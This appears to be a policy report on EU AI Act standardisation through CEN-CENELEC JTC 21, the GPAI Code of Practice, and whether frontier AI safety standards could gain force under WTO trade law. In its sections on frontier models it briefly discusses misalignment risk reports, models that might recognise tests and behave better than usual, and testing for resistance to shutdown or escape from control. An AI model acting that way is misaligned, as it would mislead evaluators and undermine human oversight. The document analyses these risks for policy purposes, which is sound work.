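There are good reasons to object to this shortcut. Relying on experts who are already active favours organisations that can afford to keep someone involved. Working groups that see a nearly finished text have less chance to change it, and a consumer group that finds a serious flaw during the enquiry may see the flawed version published before it is corrected. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measure was temporary, that the enquiry remained open to everyone, and that they had consulted the EU-funded groups representing consumers, workers, small firms and environmental interests. The Commission can also refuse to cite a rushed draft, though it was itself urging the standards bodies to hurry.

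The Commission could have written common specifications instead, since a missed deadline is one of the grounds for doing so under Article 41. In February 2026 it said it had no plans to. It preferred to keep supporting JTC 21 and perhaps to issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider only if the finished standards proved inadequate.

EU legislators postponed the duties in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted on 8 July 2026. The rules for standalone high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The rules for AI built into products such as machinery or medical devices apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. In the recitals, the legislators cited delays in preparing standards. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the rules for standalone systems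 were originally due to apply.

JTC 21's lateness contributed to the postponement of the AI Act, although the committee had no power to postpone the law itself. It was probably not the only cause, because dozens of large European companies had publicly asked for a two-year pause in July 2025. Companies that want a law delayed could in principle benefit from slow work in a committee where they have many seats. There is no evidence that anyone in JTC 21 dragged out the drafting for this reason, and a subject this new leaves plenty of room for honest disagreement.

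The first standard, EN 18286, arrived soon after the postponement. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 after a full formal vote of national members, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it as the first published standard in support of the Act. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, with effect from 14 October, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports. A provider that follows EN 18286 can now claim a presumption of conformity for its quality management system, more than a year before the duty to have such a system applies.

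At least seven other drafts were unfinished when Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) listed their progress on 10 July.

| Draft | Subject | Stage in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Public consultation until 30 July |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Public consultation until 30 July |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Public consultation until 20 August |
| prEN 18288 | Taxonomy | Public consultation until 16 July |
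| prEN 18281 | Computer vision | Consultation over, comments under review before a new vote |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | With the Commission, consultation expected in September |
| prEN 18284 | Data quality and governance | With the Commission, consultation expected in September |

The drafts on bias and data, which bear most directly on discrimination, were the only ones that had not yet reached public consultation. The standard that came first covers paperwork and responsibilities inside a company, a subject standards bodies have decades of practice with.

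### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish lists of the people who write their standards. Corporate Europe Observatory searched online for members of JTC 21, mainly through LinkedIn, where many of them describe their work, and reported in January 2025 that it had found 143.

| Affiliation | People found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
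| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the corporate experts worked for European companies and nearly a quarter for American ones. Most European companies had a single expert, while Microsoft and IBM had four each. All four experts from Chinese companies worked for Huawei.

The 55% figure combines corporations with consultancies, whose clients are unknown. The sample is also incomplete. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts. The true share of companies and consultancies could be between about two-fifths and two-thirds, depending on where the missing experts worked. People who work for companies may also be more likely to advertise their committee work on LinkedIn.

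Still, the Commission conceded in the same reply that most participants came from industry, which it called a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. But a year later it cited a survey by JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. The membership may have changed in between. The categories also differ, since a consultant who works for a technology company might count as independent in one tally and as corporate in the other. Outsiders cannot check the survey results because they are on the standards bodies' internal platform.

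The number of experts who share a view matters in JTC 21 because its working groups try to decide by consensus. A company with branches in several countries can join each country's standards body and send an expert through each. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory of hearing people from seven countries voice much the same opinion, then realising that they all had the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who had followed the committee for the consumer organisation BEUC, described experts from different countries defending comments by colleagues at the same company. These are recollections by critics of the process, and they are hard to confirm or refute because the record lists participants' countries but not their employers.

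Companies also have an advantage when drafting begins. According to Shrishak, work often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions, so a company that already has an internal policy can offer it as the basis for the text. Büthe and Mattli found that early movers have the same advantage in ISO and IEC.

Public money offsets some of this. The EU pays an average of €1.37 million a year to ANEC, which represents consumers, and €366,000 to ETUC, the European trade union confederation. This funding covers their work on all standards, not only AI. Both are active in JTC 21, and ETUC leads the inclusiveness group. Other participants include 5Rights, which works on children's rights, and Equinet, a network of equality bodies. The Commission says civil society is better represented here than in the drafting of other safety standards. This seems plausible, but most of those standards deal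 with physical equipment such as machine guards.

### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

On 12 May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for documents showing the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2. The Commission answered on 28 August that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the affiliations.

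This statement can be true even though the Commission said in January that it had access to the full list of members. The list on the standards bodies' platform gives only the national body that appointed each expert, so the Commission can see that Ireland's body appointed someone, for example, but not that the person works for Microsoft. An official who attends the meetings may well know who an expert works for, but the code of conduct forbids participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation without consent.

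By then Corporate Europe Observatory had complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The complaint relied on the rulings that treat harmonised standards as part of EU law. The organisation wanted minutes, working documents and experts' affiliations to be public, consultants to name their clients, and JTC 21 to be better balanced. In essence, it wanted the committee to follow rules like those for the expert groups that advise the Commission on legislation.

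European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she questioned the Commission's claim that it was not responsible for what standards bodies produce or how they produce it. She thought this hard to reconcile with the case law, which requires the Commission to monitor their work in detail.

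In February 2026 the Commission accepted that it had a central role, and gave three reasons against the proposed rules:

- A standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the 2024 ruling on public access does not extend to drafts and minutes.
- Publishing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.
- Members of expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider and deprive the committee of expertise.

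The third reason addresses only part of the complaint. A rule against conflicts of interest would remove industry experts from the committee, but publishing the names of their employers would exclude nobody. Codex publishes its participant lists, and food companies still attend. The first reason is legally stronger. The Court had taken no position on documents from the drafting process, as Anjinho noted in the letter asking for a further meeting, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

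Ombudsman Anjinho closed case 1974/2025/MIK on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the summary of her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society's participation. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means at its disposal to make the standards bodies more transparent, and issued a series of suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later under a headline about the Commission being asked to enhance transparency, which could give the impression that the complaint had succeeded. The Commission does not have to follow the suggestions, and they concern private organisations whose internal rules it does not control.

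### Whether a technical committee should settle questions about rights

Even if JTC 21 were perfectly balanced and open, there would be a more basic objection to using its standards to show compliance with fundamental rights. Harmonised standards used to deal mainly with physical safety, such as the size of loose parts in toys. The French academics Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell observe that the AI Act is the first law to use them for fundamental rights. The legal scholar Ho-Dac (2023) pointed out that the draft Act and the draft standardisation request both linked standards to those rights without explaining what the link meant.

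Many of the choices are not technical. Suppose a hiring system shortlists 30% of male applicants and 24% of equally qualified women. Engineers can specify how to measure the gap, how large a sample to use and how to test whether the gap is due to chance, but they have no special authority to decide whether it is acceptable for women's chances to be four-fifths of men's. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC, who has long taken part in standard-setting, asks how anyone could translate human rights into technical terms, and objects to giving the task to private parties with a financial interest in the answer. The Ombudsman also recognised in the opening letter that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how companies design and use high-risk systems.

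Consumer groups want legislators to take back some of these choices. BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) proposes that laws that rely on standards be substantive enough to leave standards bodies little discretion, and that the Commission's internal reviewers check new proposals for signs that they delegate lawmaking.

CEN and CENELEC reply that JTC 21 has attracted the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation. They point to its inclusiveness group, its workshops and surveys, and the public enquiry on each draft. The inclusiveness group also reviews a public newsletter, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which had about 500 subscribers when the Commission replied to the Ombudsman. These efforts answer the complaint about who takes part better than the complaint about what they are deciding. The Commission's reply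 addresses the second complaint more directly, since it relies on the usual checks before and after citation. Article 41 lists inadequate treatment of fundamental rights as a reason for the Commission to step in.

These checks work only if the law gives the reviewers something to check against. When the Act requires a risk to be acceptable, an official can reject a standard that ignores discrimination, but has little basis for saying that a four-fifths ratio is too low. The committee makes a political decision if it writes a number into the standard, but if it only tells providers to choose and document a suitable threshold, each provider makes that decision itself, which is worse for applicants.

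Public authorities could set such thresholds openly. In 1978 American agencies adopted a rule of thumb that if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's, this is generally evidence of discrimination. The rule is crude and statisticians have criticised it for decades, but people know who made it and whom to lobby to change it. One ratio would not suit every use of AI, and legislators could hardly debate hundreds of them. It would be reasonable to leave measurement to the committee and have the Commission set the few most important limits after public consultation. Article 41 would allow this only in part, because the Commission has to wait for the standards process to fail.

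### A separate track for general-purpose models

The Commission's current request to JTC 21 is for standards on high-risk systems, which the Act defines mainly by their use. The standards do not cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which include the models that worry many AI safety researchers most. These models have their own chapter in the Act, with duties that have applied since 2 August 2025. Their providers must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model is powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk", the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

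The Act lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance with these duties until a harmonised standard exists. The Commission published this code, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show that it complies by other adequate means. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

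The Code has somewhat less legal force than a harmonised standard, because following it does not bring the formal presumption of conformity. The difference may be small in practice. The Commission enforces these duties itself and has endorsed the Code as adequate, so it would find it awkward to argue that a company faithfully following the Code had broken the law.

Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the Code in under a year, with comments from around a thousand participants, and the Commission published successive drafts. JTC 21 has taken much longer and keeps its working documents confidential. The faster process still drew suspicion of industry influence. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reports on an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which concluded that large technology companies had structural advantages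 from early on and lobbied to weaken the text.

Parts of the Code resemble a management-system standard. Commitment 8 requires a provider to divide responsibility for systemic risk into four roles: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The provider must also give the people in these roles enough money, staff, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is devoted entirely to interpreting this commitment and adds a detailed checklist, which suggests that signatories could not easily tell from the Code what to do.

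Other parts of the Code go beyond procedures and require providers to test their models for specific dangers, such as helping to make biological weapons or escaping human control. But each provider defines its own risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk, and must justify them to the Commission. How much risk is too much is therefore as unsettled for frontier models as it is for hiring tools, but for a frontier model, the company that built it decides first. A harmonised standard could replace the providers' separate tiers and criteria with common ones. Under the present rules, though, CEN and CENELEC would write that standard through a committee like JTC 21, and the public would see less of the drafting than it did with the Code.

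## Whether AI safety standards could gain force through trade law

WTO law gave Codex food standards legal weight, and some people concerned about frontier AI want safety standards with a similar reach. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that durably reducing the risk of losing control of AI will probably require shared technical standards, enforced uniformly across the industry and borders. Cotra works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most capable AI models.

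Trade law could supply some of that enforcement if four premises hold:

1. A usable safety standard exists, or soon will.
2. A standards body that WTO judges would recognise, and that is open to every WTO member, adopts it.
3. Trade law covers the national laws that regulate AI models.
4. Governments cannot avoid the trade rules by citing national security.

Even if an AI safety standard gained force through trade law, a country with no AI safety law could continue without one, because trade law mostly constrains governments whose rules are stricter than the standard. The main safety benefit would be legal protection against trade challenges for governments that adopt the standard, which would help much only if the standard is demanding.

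### A standard precise enough to apply

A safety standard for frontier models could prescribe a procedure, a way of testing or a limit.

| Kind of standard | What the developer would have to do | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Assess and document risks, assign responsibilities, audit the results | ISO/IEC 42001 exists |
| Test method | Measure a dangerous ability in a fixed way, with set tasks, tools and time | Evaluators have methods, but no settled common ones |
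| Limit | Keep a measured ability or risk below a fixed level | No agreed levels |

In principle, a developer could meet ISO/IEC 42001 in full and still release a model that helps people make biological weapons, because the standard sets no limit on acceptable risk. Such a limit would do more for safety and would also suit trade law better, since Article 2.8 of the TBT Agreement requires governments, where appropriate, to define product requirements by performance instead of design. Codex limits are useful in disputes because laboratories in different countries can measure a concentration of 10 parts per billion and get roughly the same result.

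Nobody can do that yet for the dangers that most worry AI safety researchers. Some of the best public evidence comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and from METR's reviews of its work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out eight claims about misalignment, which means a model behaving in ways its developers did not intend. One is that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to exist without Anthropic knowing. The company also lists ways it could be wrong, such as dangerous abilities changing suddenly as models grow, or models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes. Testing a steak doesn't change the residues in it, but a model that recognises a test might behave better than usual.

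In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought in October that Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk, and a review with that limitation cannot support a certificate of safety.

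Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions.

A finding that models are safe because they are weak stops applying as they get stronger, and evaluators are struggling to tell how strong they are. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated could solve, and METR could not put an upper bound on its abilities. Relying partly on information from Anthropic, METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The problem had grown by November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving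 rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

The limits that companies set for themselves have not been stable enough to copy into a standard. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. By August the company had updated its threshold for such automation. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A trade tribunal would have little chance of settling whether a model has crossed a threshold if a developer and a reviewer with extensive access to its data can disagree about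 it.

Tests for narrower dangers may be easier to standardise. For example, testers can count how many known security flaws a model finds in a fixed set of programs, and a standard could start there. A measurement can also become law without being good, as the ISO cigarette test did. But for loss of control, Cotra thinks the field lacks the prerequisites for a conversation about standards: a shared understanding of the current risk, of what companies are doing about it and of how well that works. Procedural standards are therefore the ones ready for trade law, though they do the least for safety.

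### A body that WTO judges would recognise

The most obvious candidate is SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC. By August 2025 it had published 37 standards and was working on 47 more. It would probably pass the openness test that WTO judges applied in the tuna dispute, since any country's standards body can join. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (Azevedo, 2024) reports that in September 2024 SC 42 had 40 participating members and 25 observers, with limited representation from Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and South Asia. A complainant could still rely on its standards, because the countries that don't take part haven't been excluded.

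Much of the knowledge about testing frontier models is held outside open standards bodies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. Ten governments and the European Commission have AI safety institutes, but could not simply turn them into a standards body if membership were by invitation. Such groups can draft a good test, but to give it weight under the TBT Agreement they would probably need to hand it to an open body, whose members could then weaken it.

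The open bodies have been broadening their AI work. At a summit in Seoul in December 2025, ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) issued a joint statement with four commitments. The first two, listed in ANSI's *International Standards Organizations Issue Seoul Statement on AI Standards* (2025), are to bring "socio-technical dimensions" into standards and to deepen understanding of how standards and human rights interact. The other two, listed in ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025), are to make the community of participants more inclusive and to do more public-private work on building AI skills. None of the four mentions dangerous capabilities or limits on them.

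The WTO did not co-issue the Seoul statement, but ISO and IEC keep its TBT Committee informed about their AI work, so trade officials can learn about upcoming standards.

### Goods, downloads and online services

The trade rules that give standards the most force apply to goods, but most people use frontier models over the internet. A single safety law may cover a model however it reaches the customer, but WTO judges may have to assess different parts of that law under different agreements.

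| How the customer gets the model | Agreement that probably applies | Effect of an international standard |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a car, robot or medical device | TBT Agreement | Governments must use it as a basis for their rules, with exceptions, and may gain a presumption by following it |
| As a file to download | Unsettled | Depends on whether judges treat the file as a good |
| Through a website or another company's software | Services agreement | Judges may have to take it into account, but it brings no presumption |

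In *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제*, 고 (2026), a South Korean trade ministry official, sees a second difficulty besides this mixture of goods and services. The negotiators designed the TBT Agreement for tangible goods with fixed characteristics, whereas AI systems change over time. A bicycle frame stays the same after it passes its test, but a developer may alter an online model several times within months.

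The TBT Agreement may not cover rules about how a company behaves. A technical regulation must lay down characteristics of a product, or of processes and production methods related to those characteristics. In 2014 the Appellate Body overturned a finding that an EU ban on seal products was a technical regulation, partly because the ban's exceptions depended on who had hunted the seal and why. A law requiring a developer to appoint a risk officer and keep records might fall outside the agreement for similar reasons. So might a management-system standard, because the agreement's definition of a standard also concerns products and related processes. Procedural standards, which are ready first, may therefore fit the agreement least well.

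For online models, the main text is the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), which gives standards a much smaller role. Each WTO member lists in a schedule the service sectors it has opened to foreign suppliers and the terms of access. Article VI:5 bars a government from undermining those commitments with technical standards that are unclear or more burdensome than necessary, if nobody could reasonably have expected them when it made the commitments. When WTO judges decide whether a government has complied, they must take account of the international standards that the government itself applies.

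The last condition almost reverses the logic of the TBT Agreement. If a country ignores an ISO standard on AI, there is no standard "applied by that Member" to take into account. If it follows the standard, that counts in its favour but creates no presumption of compliance. The duty also doesn't apply in sectors the country never opened.

WTO members committed in Article VI:4 of the General Agreement on Trade in Services to write fuller rules on technical standards for services. About 70 of them eventually agreed on a set of rules for services regulation, which they are adding to their own schedules of commitments. Under these rules, governments need only encourage open and transparent drafting of technical standards.

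The scope of the schedules is also uncertain. Many date from the mid-1990s and refer to "computer services". In a 2009 case about Chinese restrictions on music distribution, the Appellate Body read a general term in China's schedule as covering electronic distribution too, so it might read "computer services" to include a chatbot. An outright ban on a foreign model could then count as a quota of zero. In 2005 the Appellate Body ruled that a US ban on internet gambling was such a quota, although it accepted that protecting public morals could in principle justify such a ban.

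A complainant can bring claims under both agreements. Since a 1997 case about bananas, WTO judges have accepted that one measure can affect trade in both goods and services and come under both sets of rules.

### What governments have done so far

Governments have mostly treated AI rules as TBT matters without waiting for a ruling. Azevedo estimates that by July 2024 they had notified around 500 measures on digital products to the TBT Committee, and that about 51 of these had led to specific trade concerns. The most active governments included the United States, Brazil, the EU and China. The figures come from a keyword search that Azevedo sorted by hand, and they cover products ranging from drones to 5G equipment, so they are a rough count of measures on digital products and not a count of AI laws.

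The best-documented dispute is over the EU's draft AI Act. In March 2022 China objected that the draft's definition of an AI system was too broad, and asked the EU to drop national authorities' power to demand a system's source code. The EU answered that the definition had to allow for future technology and drew on one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It said authorities could see source code only after a reasoned request, when they needed it to check a high-risk system. From November 2022 China also questioned the testing procedures and whether the penalties were proportionate.

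The final Act suggests that this pressure achieved little. It kept the provision on access to source code and raised the maximum fine from the draft's 6% of a company's worldwide turnover to 7%. The definition of AI moved closer to the OECD's, but European companies and legislators had wanted that too. China did not base its main objections on an international safety standard because none existed for the Act's requirements, but a future complainant might have one to cite.

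Trade agreements have added AI clauses, though so far these create few duties. Azevedo counted five agreements with provisions specifically on AI by 2024:

- Australia and Singapore's digital economy agreement
- the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement between Singapore, Chile and New Zealand
- the United Kingdom and Singapore's digital economy agreement
- the United Kingdom and New Zealand's free trade agreement
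- South Korea and Singapore's digital partnership agreement.

Most of these clauses encourage the parties to cooperate on frameworks for trustworthy and safe AI. The agreement between the United Kingdom and Singapore goes furthest, covering technical standards, algorithmic transparency and joint testing. None of the five sets a safety limit or makes an international AI standard a benchmark, as the SPS Agreement did with Codex standards. Singapore is a party to four of the five agreements, so they represent fewer governments than their number suggests.

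Other digital trade rules could hinder safety testing. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, for instance, bars governments from demanding access to source code, or to algorithms expressed in it, as a condition of selling software. Regulators may still demand access for a specific investigation or inspection. It isn't clear whether a duty to submit every new model would count as a specific investigation or inspection, or whether a model's weights, the numbers set during training, count as source code. Testers can partly avoid these questions by examining a model only through the interface that customers use, but they may learn less that way.

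In July 2024, about 90 members in the wider WTO negotiations on electronic commerce settled on a text that left out source code because they could not agree on it. The European Parliament (2026) has since adopted a resolution on AI and trade that stresses the WTO's importance for deploying AI in international trade. This importance is a reason to want common rules, but it has more to do with spreading AI than with making it safe.

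### How far national security lets governments escape

The WTO's agreements on goods and services both let a government take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances. These include war or another emergency in international relations, and trade that supplies a military establishment. If a government could exempt any AI rule just by declaring it a security measure, an international standard would have little legal effect.

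WTO panels have not accepted that each country is the sole judge of its own security. In 2019, in a case about Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit, a panel held that WTO panels can decide whether an emergency exists, but that the government has wide discretion over how to respond. The United States rejects this view. It lost on the same point over its steel and aluminium tariffs in 2022, then appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the case. It restated its position in a December 2025 paper on WTO reform.

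A general fear that a model might help terrorists would not easily qualify as an emergency in international relations. A ban on models from a hostile country would be easier to defend on that ground. A government can also cite national security as a legitimate objective under Article 2.2 of the TBT Agreement, but its rule then has to pass the agreement's ordinary tests.

Countries are therefore not automatically excused from following an international standard, but exceptions are not rare. An exception could protect a strict safety law or a protectionist one, so exceptions reduce both the danger from a weak standard and the benefit of a strong one.

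American and Chinese policy in 2026 makes it likely that governments will rely heavily on security arguments. At the AI summit in New Delhi that February, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios rejected global governance of AI. But the American government supports voluntary standards led by industry, and its standards agency, NIST, began an initiative on standards for AI agents the same month. The United States is home to most of the leading developers, so it could refuse to accept an international safety rule for itself and still bring a trade complaint when another country's tests go beyond an ISO standard.

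China is more willing to work through international organisations and aims to lead in writing AI standards by 2035. Azevedo, citing The Economist, writes that China has sought leading posts in standards bodies, favoured the ITU, where governments have more influence, and signed more than 100 bilateral agreements on standards. China also complains when others go beyond technical criteria. According to Third World Network, a non-profit that follows WTO talks, China told other members in 2026 that the EU's revised Cybersecurity Act used "non-technical risks" to target 18 sectors arbitrarily.

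China's complaint raises a problem that safety standards cannot solve. Even if a model passes every test, a government may exclude it because of where its developer is based. If governments do this, a certificate of compliance will not open their markets, and developers will have less to gain from earning one.

### A release-testing law before a WTO panel

Suppose a country bars the release of any AI model above a certain size until independent testers clear it. The testers check whether the model gives serious help with biological weapons and whether it resists being shut down. An international standard requires only that developers assess and document their models' risks and decide for themselves whether to release them. A foreign developer wants to sell household robots that run on its new model, and the developer's government complains under the TBT Agreement.

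The law's limit on how dangerous a model may be looks like a technical regulation, and its testing requirement is a conformity assessment procedure. The complainant has to prove most of the case.

| Issue | Who must prove what | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agreement covers the law | The complainant: that the law sets characteristics for a product | Probably yes for the robot |
| Whether there is a relevant international standard (Article 2.4) | The complainant: that an open, recognised body issued a standard for this kind of product | Doubtful, because the standard concerns the developer's organisation |
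| Whether the country used it as a basis (2.4) | The complainant: that the law contradicts the standard or ignores relevant parts of it | Uncertain |
| Whether the standard would do the job (2.4) | The complainant: that internal risk management is effective and appropriate for the country's aims | Probably not |
| Whether the law restricts trade too much (2.2) | The complainant: that a less restrictive alternative would protect people as well | Uncertain |
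| Whether the testing is too strict (5.1.2) | The complainant: that it goes beyond what the country needs for adequate confidence | Uncertain |
| Whether the law discriminates (2.1) | The complainant: that it disadvantages foreign models. The country: that the reason for this is legitimate and even-handed | The country's greatest risk |

Whether the country had used the standard as a basis for its law would depend on the standard's wording. If the law required everything in the standard and added outside testing, the country could argue that the addition does not contradict the standard. The complainant would reply that the standard leaves the release decision to the developer and the law takes it away. If the standard expressly allowed governments to require further checks, the country should win this point easily.

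Poor measurement helps the country on the question of effectiveness, because the complainant would have to prove that internal risk management keeps dangerous models off the market. METR's doubts about Anthropic's own risk assessment would make that harder to prove.

The same uncertainty makes it harder for the country to defend its tests. Suppose outside testers would catch eight of every ten dangerous models and internal reviews only six. Internal reviews would then fail as an alternative because they protect people less well. But no such figures exist, so if the complainant argues that outside tests catch no more than internal ones, the country has no data to refute this. WTO judges do, however, accept qualitative evidence. In their 2007 ruling on Brazil's ban on imported retreaded tyres, they recognised that some measures take time to show results. They must also consider how serious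 the consequences would be if the measure failed, which favours caution about biological weapons.

A discrimination claim is the most dangerous because it doesn't require an international standard. Only a few companies train models above a high size threshold, and most countries have no such company. The law might therefore stop every foreign frontier model while exempting all the smaller domestic ones. In 2012 the United States lost a case over its ban on clove cigarettes, which came mostly from Indonesia, because it had exempted menthol cigarettes, which were mostly American. The country in this example would need evidence that larger models are more dangerous, and that it would test a domestic model of the same size.

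Frequent updates add another difficulty. Under Article 5.2.7, when a manufacturer changes a product, the new assessment may cover only what is necessary to establish that the product still complies. The importing country might want to repeat all its tests after each update, since a small change in training can alter a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. The developer would argue that this is more than necessary. No WTO ruling has applied this provision to a product like an AI model.

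The country could avoid much of the argument by copying the standard and dropping the outside tests. It could then claim the presumption in Article 2.5. As Azevedo points out, the presumption does not cover conformity assessment, but it would still give the country more legal security than the stricter law would.

If the developer offered the same model only online, its government would have to challenge the testing rule under GATS instead. It would have to show that the country with the stricter law had opened the relevant sector, and then that the rule either was both unduly burdensome and unforeseeable or amounted to a quota. The international standard would matter only if that country applied it. The stricter law is therefore harder to challenge when it covers an online model than when it covers a robot running the same model.

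### One test for many markets

The strongest argument for using trade law is that it could spare everyone repeated testing. If ten countries each require a separate six-week test and the developer must take them one after another, clearance takes more than a year. If they all accept the first result, it takes six weeks. Running the tests in parallel would also save time, but it would need ten teams of evaluators, and few people can do this work. If every country accepted one test, the same people could examine the model more thoroughly.

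Article 6.1 of the TBT Agreement requires governments to accept test results from other countries whenever possible, once they are satisfied that the foreign procedures are as good as their own. Article 6.3 encourages them to negotiate mutual recognition agreements. A common standard for test methods would make it much easier for officials to be satisfied with foreign procedures, because they would know what the laboratory had done.

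Countries without an AI regulator could gain the most. A small country cannot test a frontier model itself, but it could require a certificate from a tester who follows the international method, much as many poorer countries rely on Codex limits. If a powerful government called the requirement an excuse for protectionism, the country could reply that it was based on the international method.

A country's bargaining power would still be limited. A company can withhold an online model from a small country at little cost, and large markets can lose access too. In 2024 Meta kept a new group of models out of the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. A common standard would strengthen that power only if enough countries adopted it at about the same time.

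### Slow standards and scarce expertise

These gains depend on what the standard contains, and the companies it would regulate hold much of the knowledge needed to write it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could accelerate other developers. This concern is reasonable, since publishing the information might make the risks worse, but a standards committee would have to write its rules without that evidence. According to METR, much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so even full access would not have settled everything.

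Codex faced a milder version of this problem with ractopamine, because outside scientists could in principle repeat the manufacturer's study, whereas they cannot repeat an experiment on an unreleased AI model. Cotra argues that companies and evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outside scientists can help write standards. Those scientists would also be harmed by a catastrophe but have less to gain from moving fast, so they would probably weigh safety against speed differently.

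Time is an equally serious obstacle. An ISO project that started in February 2026 could run until February 2029 before the central office cancelled it for lateness. Within the first six months, METR had tested a new Claude model and found its hardest tasks too easy to measure the model's abilities, and Anthropic had updated its thresholds for AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. Any numerical limit in the draft would probably have been out of date before the first ballot. A committee could avoid this by standardising how to run and report a test and leaving the limit to regulators, which is the approach EU law takes to cigarettes.

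An outdated standard can also keep its legal effect. A government that had copied the old text could still claim the presumption until the standards body withdrew or replaced the standard. A government that wanted to go further than the old text could argue under Article 2.4 that the standard had become ineffective, perhaps because of a "fundamental technological" problem, but Azevedo notes that WTO judges have not yet interpreted that exception.

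A weak international standard would probably do more damage to stricter laws while they are being drafted than in a trade dispute. A complainant would have a hard time winning the release-testing case on the standard alone and, even if it won, might be unable to enforce the ruling. While a ministry is still drafting its law, however, a trade official who points out that the international standard requires only internal documentation gives opponents of outside testing a respectable argument, and a small country may give in to avoid a dispute. It would therefore be better to agree on test methods before a procedural standard becomes the accepted benchmark, although one such standard, ISO/IEC 42001, has been available since 2023.

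## Safeguards against capture, and routes outside trade law

Standards bodies and governments have tried several ways to stop an industry from weakening a standard, or to limit the damage if it does, with mixed results.

### Disclosing who the experts work for

Disclosure addresses hidden influence, such as a company that speaks through several countries' delegations at once. Codex publishes its participant lists. This did not rebalance its committees, since food companies have continued to attend, but it gave critics evidence that nobody has for JTC 21, the committee writing Europe's AI standards. In JTC 21's case, the Ombudsman's inquiry led to suggestions but did not create a duty to name experts' employers.

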